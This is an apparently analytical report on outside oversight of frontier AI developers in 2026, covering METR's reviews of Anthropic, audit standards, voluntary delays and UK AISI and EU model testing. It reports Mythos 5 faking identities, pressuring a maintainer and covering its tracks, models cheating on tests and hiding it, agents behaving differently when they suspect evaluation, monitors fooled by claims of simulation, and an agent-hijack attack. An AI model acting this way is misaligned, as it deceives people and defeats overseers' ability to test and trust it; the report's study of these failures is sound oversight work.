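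METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found a flaw in evidence that sounded reassuring about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the most sceptical answer available was that the chance was below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, the survey would still have recorded nobody who believed the model met the threshold.

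Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, but didn't follow up with the employees who had given reassuring ones. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but relied heavily on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of the model automating a scientific field.

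### Did Anthropic change anything?

METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result, and wrote a second version of its May review on that assumption. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed both the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and a revision the company sent three weeks later. The survey correction made the report more accurate, but it concerned one respondent and did not change the conclusion.

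Outside review led indirectly to a more important discovery. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found the three break-ins it disclosed that month. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company noticed a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that they revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

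Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, because it had to put its records in order for an outsider. The company might eventually have noticed the missing transcripts anyway, but a month had passed since its first search. I find this the most convincing case of outside review changing what a developer knew, and therefore what it told the organisations affected.

The terms of review have changed too.

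| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | METR's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026, automated research | A non-public supplement and answers to questions | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing | Risk very low, evidence in the report inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing | Risk low, report far from adequate |
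| November 2026, automated research | The private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact; redacted most of the best evidence | Risk low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

METR had said in May that it wanted to move away from general vetoes, so the later terms were closer to what it had asked for. But no public evidence shows that METR's criticism led Anthropic to hold back a model or strengthen a particular safeguard.

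### Six evaluators with desks

Anthropic gave outside evaluators wider access after Amodei promised, in a September 2026 essay, to embed them at the company. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

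Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the plan would fail because METR lacks independence and staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties.

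METR's published criticism partly answers the first objection, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call its host's report far from adequate. The other two objections are harder to dismiss. Six people are about a fifth of METR's staff, so teams of that size at five leading developers would leave nobody for other work. Anthropic can also make its reviewers leave, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

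Deeper access for reviewers has also left the public with less to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but outsiders have to take its reasoning partly on trust. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very unsure how to interpret it.

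One difference between the private and public versions has become public. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

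The public statement was accurate if the central estimate was right, but it was misleading about how close the judgment was. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No outsider could have made that argument with much confidence without access to the private version.

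### How much can an audit establish?

A favourable review can mean anything from reviewers finding that a company's documents look consistent to reviewers searching the company and concluding that it is not deceiving them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit.

| Level | What auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
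| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Assess risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
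| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review, based on a document that Anthropic wrote, seems close to the first level. The embedded team is a step towards the second. Neither could rule out that a determined developer had hidden something important, so private review still works best with companies that intend to be honest, which are also the most likely to invite a reviewer in.

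Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for example because the company has changed the model. They also propose rules for auditors' independence, including disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. The non-profit would be based on the board that oversees American accounting firms, and government would approve its standards. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have practical knowledge of auditing but also stand to benefit from more of it.

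How to pay auditors remains unresolved. Direct payment by the developer creates the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. Philanthropic funding removes the conflict but may not be enough to support many large audit teams, and a levy on developers would require a law.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes making private overseers part of the legal system. Governments would set the goals, license private regulators to pursue them, and require companies to buy oversight from one of them. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

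In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a system that developers could choose to join. Government would authorise several private bodies to certify that developers met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm caused by users who misused their models. Ball prefers competing private bodies to a central regulator partly because a government agency would be unlikely to adapt fast enough.

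Competition among certifiers can also reward lax ones. In an example with invented figures, a developer faces a 2% chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit over user misuse, an expected cost of $40 million a year. A strict certifier costs $15 million a year, including the safety work it requires, and a lax one costs $5 million.

| Choice | Expected value of protection | Cost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
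| Strict certifier | $40 million | $15 million | $25 million |
| Lax certifier, with no government check | $40 million | $5 million | $35 million |
| Lax certifier, with a 30% chance that government removes it and the protection lapses | $28 million | $5 million | $23 million |

The developer prefers the strict certifier only if the chance of removal exceeds 25%. Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, but someone in government still has to recognise a lax certifier. That requires fewer experts than inspecting every model, though they need to know almost as much. The same is true of Hadfield and Clark's licences.

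Ball's bargain also does not cover accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. No user misused OpenAI's models in that attack, so a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a claim over it. A developer mainly worried about such accidents would gain little by opting in. For a developer mainly worried about misuse, certification would replace the threat of lawsuits with a certifier's judgement, and the public would be worse off if the certifier were weak.

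### Two delays that nobody ordered

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

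This delay is better evidence of restraint than most, because the planned release month and the reason for the delay are both public. It is harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up by waiting. It had another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two for an upgrade.

Anthropic delayed its next model at an earlier stage, before the main training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

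Because smaller-scale research continued, the delay had a limited effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The estimate comes from a model, but it suggests that six weeks without a training run should not be counted as six weeks of extra safety.

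### Why would a company hold back?

Both companies already faced possible fines in California and the EU. But no regulator is known to have demanded either delay, and SB 53's fines are too small to have worried either company much.

Liability explains OpenAI's decision better than Anthropic's. OpenAI already faced lawsuits and a warning from 15 attorneys general when it shelved the model. If it had released a model that its own tests had found deceptive, those tests would have been valuable evidence for anyone the model later harmed. A court seems much less likely to have faulted Anthropic for starting a training run on time.

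OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the shelving. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files does not want one that exceeds its instructions, and customers had particular cause to worry after the July attack. If those reasons contributed, the shelving was partly quality control. Reputation would then protect well against faults that customers notice, but poorly against risks that fall mostly on other people, as with the chemical industry's accidents and emissions.

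The prospect of regulation may have mattered more to Anthropic. Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down, and the company had drafted a federal bill that would have overridden much state law. Delaying its own training made it easier to argue that others could do the same. Amodei describes the company's long-standing strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading developer raises standards by showing that responsible development is possible. Anthropic's leaders may also believe that the risks justify the delay. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic has given up a good deal for its safety measures, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced it to take them.

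The public record is not enough to tell which of these motives applied, and a company can have several at once. In OpenAI's case, at least, holding the model back also depended on the company's own staff finding the fault first. No outside reviewer is known to have played a part in that decision.

Anthropic delayed the training run after dropping its promise to slow down or stop. The company chose the date and length of the delay and can end it at any time. If a rival released a much better model in the meantime, neither METR nor the White House accord could stop Anthropic from starting the run early.

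## What has voluntary government testing changed?

UK AISI and CAISI can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees, and neither can block the release. Their findings have still led OpenAI or Anthropic to change safeguards in at least three documented cases. No public record shows either institute delaying a release.

According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute was testing models before release by February 2024. Late that year, it published joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its US counterpart, which later became CAISI. The institute can also test open-weight models without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download them, and it does so. In 2026 it found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

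### How a test works

The details vary by agreement, but a pre-release test goes roughly like this:

1. The institute identifies a model it wants to examine. In 2024 UK AISI said it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. The developer decides whether to share the model, in which version and how long before release.
2. The developer provides access, often to more than customers will get. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.
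3. The testers measure what the model can do with its protections off, since a filter that blocks dangerous answers also hides what the model knows. They also try to get past the protections when they are on.
4. The testers report their findings to the developer and inform their own government.
5. The developer decides whether to fix a fault before release, after it or not at all.

OpenAI and UK AISI worked together on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from May to August 2025. But developers typically give outside evaluators limited time, which makes a dangerous capability easier to miss, and evaluators without legal powers can only ask for more time.

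To test hacking skills, UK AISI places a model in a simulated computer network and gives it a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute's alignment tests give a model a chance to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and confirmed no cases of sabotage. The institute has also begun attacking the monitors that AI companies use to watch their internal agents.

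### Three changed safeguards

| Product | Tester | What the developer did | Who reported the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Fixed security flaws | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI | Improved protections against biological misuse | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's safeguards against misuse | Both | Strengthened them after tests of several versions | Anthropic |

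In the first and clearest case, CAISI's researchers combined flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a known way of hijacking AI agents, and could then take over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, a summary of the company's account. The attack required knowledge of both ordinary computer security and AI models, and CAISI had to develop new test methods to find it, though OpenAI might eventually have found the problem itself.

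Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two institutes with findings that helped the company improve its defences. The institutes tested several versions of these defences, so they could see whether later ones held up better. This makes the company's account more convincing than one based on a single test and a promise to improve. The account of UK AISI's work on biological misuse is harder to assess, because the public descriptions do not link specific improvements to specific findings.

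NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also said that both companies had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of the research. It referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details, so its statement adds little independent confirmation. All three cases date from 2025 and come from two companies. Other developers may have made changes without announcing them, or may have chosen not to disclose findings.

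Broader figures also suggest that safeguards have improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Several hours is enough to discourage a casual user but not a determined attacker, and every system tested was still vulnerable. Companies were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons, so the institute can take credit for only part of the improvement.

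### Findings that did not stop a release

The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that publicly available jailbreaks defeated the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in most cases during the joint 2024 test. Anthropic released the model that autumn. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses at the time, which may help explain why nobody treated the result as a reason to delay the release.

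UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in 2026. A few weeks after the release, the institute published results from new simulations in which the model attacked outsiders' software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI knew about this tendency and released the model after considering it, or whether the institute discovered it too late to affect the release.

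Outsiders often face this problem because much of the institutes' work stays private. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations published by UK AISI, although the institute had tested 22 unnamed models. Testers had made 1.8 million attempts to get past those models' safeguards. The institute has since published results for several named models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It is reasonable to withhold some findings because a detailed account of an unfixed weakness would help attackers, but secrecy prevents outsiders from counting the faults that developers chose not to fix.

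### When the test itself went wrong

On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They found that a model had proposed malicious code to a real, public software project. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. But the models' unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed it.

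UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One copy of the model also left messages offering to work with others, and later copies used the accounts it had left behind.

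The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and, as its agreements with the developers allowed, switched off filters that normally block hacking. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so that completing it appeared to require going out of bounds. But in other runs, Mythos 5 misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to finish the task properly.

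Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees on the main facts. It reports unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5; the tenth run in UK AISI's count used GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic did not put all the blame on the test conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company calling the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

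UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months and resumed most testing around 1 October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) describes tighter internet controls, live monitoring and new checks on how staff design each test. Private testers have had similar trouble. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed separately all happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake.

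Testing a model with its safeguards off shows more accurately what it can do, but it also gives a government tester custody of a more dangerous model than any customer can use. The tester therefore needs to be good at containing models as well as measuring them. A legal right to obtain models would increase that responsibility but would not provide the engineers needed to handle it.

### What UK AISI learned from the incident

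The institute then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. AI agents on long tasks summarise their earlier work so they can continue after filling their working memory. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation where it could not harm anyone.

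Asking a model what it would do is evidently a poor substitute for watching it work. When Järviniemi and colleagues added about four pieces of evidence that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it was working on the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when they also added a section telling it not to. They suspect motivated reasoning, because the model's bad arguments always supported the conclusion that its target was simulated.

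A second experiment put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the others did so in more than 8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model usually stated in its reasoning that the responses from the simulated internet were fabricated.

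UK AISI shared the transcripts with Anthropic and METR, so the failed test gave the developer detailed evidence about its model. The test also showed that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a false claim that the target is simulated and let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents.

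Newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated runs. The newer models did so much more often, so UK AISI could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

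### What happens when a model suspects a test?

By December, the problem of models recognising that they were being tested had grown. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's pre-release tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon noted in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

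A test is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks the rules in half of the runs where it does not suspect a test, and in none of the runs where it does. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of test runs, testers will see it break the rules in (1 − *a*) × 50% of them. The share for ordinary use below is invented.

| Setting | Runs in which the model suspects a test | Runs in which it breaks the rules |
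| --- | --- | --- |
| A test of a model as unsuspecting as Mythos 5 | 2% | 49% |
| A test of a model as suspicious as Mythos 5.2 | 96% | 2% |
| Ordinary use of either model | 10% | 45% |

In this example the two models are equally dangerous to customers, but the second looks about 25 times safer in testing. Testers could limit their analysis to runs where the model did not suspect a test, but only 40 of 1,000 runs would qualify, and those might be unusual in other ways.

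The example exaggerates the likely effect. A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a well-behaved model would act the same either way. There is little evidence on how much suspicion changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often a close relative of Mythos 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut. Adding one sentence saying that the task measured its behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, the same sentence cut the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single artificial setting, and peralice called the results very tentative.

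Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the change was for better or worse. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the model's awareness of being tested.

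This problem affects the EU's AI Office and a private reviewer as much as UK AISI. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but that doesn't make the model less likely to recognise the test. The American counties with cleaner air on monitored days are only a partial parallel, because people there timed the pollution and an honest official could have stopped doing so. An honest developer may want its model to behave consistently but not know how to make it do so.

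Testers currently rely mostly on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it suspects a test, and that reasoning may become less informative. iFeng reports that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those that would take about six. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also notice a test without leaving any sign that it had.

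Models can also mislead testers about their skills. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models UK AISI checked had cheated on hacking tests, and that most did not admit it when asked. Undetected cheating will make a model look more capable than it is, and hiding misconduct will make it look safer, so testers cannot assume that their results err on the cautious side.

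Testers might recover some of what they are losing by making simulations more realistic, examining a model's internal activity or studying records of its ordinary use. All three methods require expertise, and testers also need the developer's permission or a legal right to access a model's internals or customers' conversations.

### Why do developers keep cooperating?

One explanation for companies' cooperation is that the testers are useful to them. Anthropic says governments bring unique capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. OpenAI learned about a dangerous flaw in its agent from researchers who had no wish to exploit it. The cooperation has also spread. UK AISI announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. If this explanation is right, governments can gain more access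 by building a more expert institute.

Another explanation is that developers cooperate because the testers cause them little trouble. An institute that needs access to a company's next model has a reason not to embarrass the company over its current one. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth". The UK government also said that its first public report on UK AISI's findings was not intended to make policy recommendations.

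UK AISI's record in 2026 suggests that it does not avoid all confrontation. It published a detailed account of Mythos 5 deceiving real people, named GPT-5.6 Sol in the same report and later publicised GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations. It could have settled these matters privately, especially as the July incident also exposed its own mistakes. However, the institute was criticising how models behaved, and no public case shows either institute urging a company to hold a model back.

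The three safeguard changes fit both explanations because they were a small burden on the developers compared with a delayed release. Any sensible company would spend a day fixing a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' agents. It would be more revealing if, just before an important launch, a tester found a fault that took months to fix. Neither the institutes nor the developers have publicly reported such a case.

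Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI to test, four weeks after the institute had publicised Mythos 5's misconduct in a report. Anthropic has not explained its decision. It looks like a punishment for publishing the findings, but the same report named an OpenAI model, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra.

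## Why did Britain test Claude Mythos before the EU could?

UK AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 was unusual. For most of 2026, the institute got access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are exceptionally good at hacking, well before any EU body did. It had no legal right to this access. The EU had a binding law, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

Press reports often confuse the versions of Mythos. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, for example, dates the launch of Mythos 5 to April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Mythos 5 followed in June.

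| Version | Release in 2026 | UK AISI | EU bodies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April, for selected partners | Tested it before release, and a newer version by May | No access by mid-May |
| Mythos 5 | June, for approved partners | Testing it by July | ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, for selected US organisations | No test before release | ENISA still without it on 10 September |
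| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Tested it before release | No access reported |

### The EU asks for Mythos Preview

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so they could fix weaknesses in their software first, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

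UK AISI published its hacking results on 13 April, six days after Anthropic's announcement. The model completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and the institute estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds that the model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. UK AISI separately tested whether pre-release versions of the model would sabotage AI safety research.

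A month later the institute had a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the April version had failed to complete, in three of ten.

European officials had seen neither version. Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies in April, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, though it had not been able to test the model. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access.

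The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament on 6 May that the office's analysis showed Claude Mythos had significant capabilities, and confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not led to access (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The analysis presumably relied on documents and other people's tests.

By contrast, OpenAI that same month offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own model for finding security flaws, along with briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said the aim was to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves.

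Osborne's explanation complicates the comparison between Britain and the EU. UK AISI wanted Mythos to measure how dangerous it was, while many of the Europeans asking for it wanted to find security flaws in their own banks, software and public systems before attackers did. A body well suited to one of these jobs may be poorly suited to the other, so the EU's failure in the spring was only partly a failure to obtain a model for oversight.

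### Britain misses a model as the EU gains one

Anthropic agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months, counting from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* counts five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview. The shorter figure tracks a single model, but the longer one better describes how long the EU went without any Mythos model. By comparison, ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

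By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had already replaced it with Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. ENISA still had no access to the newer model, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 either. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that it lacked access. The Next Web reported that UK officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American AI companies.

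METR (2026), an American non-profit, reports that Anthropic did give it 10 business days of access to Mythos 5.1 before release. But METR was studying the model's ability to do AI research, so its work could not replace a government test of hacking or of misconduct during hacking tasks. On misconduct, outsiders had Anthropic's own figures, from simulations in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that a later test can still find problems, but that the institute had missed the period when a developer can change safeguards before launch.

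On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The loss to the institute was probably smaller for these three models than for Mythos 5.1, because it could study them after their public release.

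### When did UK AISI get its access back?

The public record does not show exactly when UK AISI received Mythos 5.2, but it must have been before 9 November, because AISI tested the model before release.

UK AISI probably regained access after American policy changed. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the Telegraph's 11 October report that the Trump administration had dropped its request. If Anthropic waited for that change, it restored access during the four weeks between the report and the launch.

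An earlier date is possible. METR (2026) dates its own observations of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, so Anthropic was sharing a version with at least one outside tester by then. The administration may also have told the companies about its policy change some time before a newspaper found out.

### Did expertise open the door?

In April, Anthropic had good reason to prefer UK AISI to an EU body. By September 2025, according to Ticong, the company was already giving the institute's researchers models at several stages of development, unreleased configurations and internal security information. The institute also had simulated networks ready, which a new tester would have had to build before learning much about the model.

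Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said UK AISI had a proven record.

But OpenAI offered its hacking model to the AI Office in May, when the office was still almost as unknown, so a developer with other reasons to cooperate evidently did not need to see a long record first. Expertise also cannot easily explain what happened in September, because nothing suggests that UK AISI had become less skilled since July. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought that UK AISI still had more overall capacity than CAISI.

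But UK AISI's reputation for security had suffered when its July test of Mythos 5 went wrong, and a cautious developer might hesitate to send the same testers a stronger version a few weeks later. UK AISI also paused its riskiest hacking tests until about 1 October, and Anthropic had paused some of its own outside hacking tests.

These pauses could explain part of the exclusion, but I doubt they explain all of it, because UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release during the same period, when OpenAI was warning about that model's hacking abilities. Anthropic could also have shared Mythos 5.1 for tests of its honesty or its willingness to break rules, since those tests do not require a live internet connection.

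### Did the EU's new powers produce access?

In May, Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 less than six weeks after those powers began, so the threat appears to have worked.

The June agreement complicates this explanation, since Anthropic made it before the Commission could demand anything. The company may have agreed because it knew the Commission would soon have that power, or it may have been willing anyway and needed the summer to arrange the details. The Commission has not said whether its powers made a difference. Regnier attributed the result to "constructive engagement".

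ENISA also cannot fine a developer or order it to change a model, because enforcing the act is the AI Office's job. Article 55 only lists duties for developers, although The Next Web cites it in presenting ENISA's access as an early example of the act being applied. The Commission has not announced any use of its own power to evaluate models. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received, so the agency may be testing a model with some of its safeguards still on.

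The Commission's powers did not immediately get ENISA the newest version, and it is unclear whether they could have. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, and the act mainly covers models on the EU market. Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who helped draft the act, had given the same reason for the EU's exclusion from Mythos Preview in April. A developer can therefore weaken the EU's claim to a model by keeping it out of Europe, though doing so means losing European customers.

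In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen, asking for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. The following month, Anthropic agreed in principle to provide access. The letter may have helped, but the Commission had already been negotiating for weeks. The members had no power over Anthropic and could only make it embarrassing for the Commission to give up.

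### Washington's part

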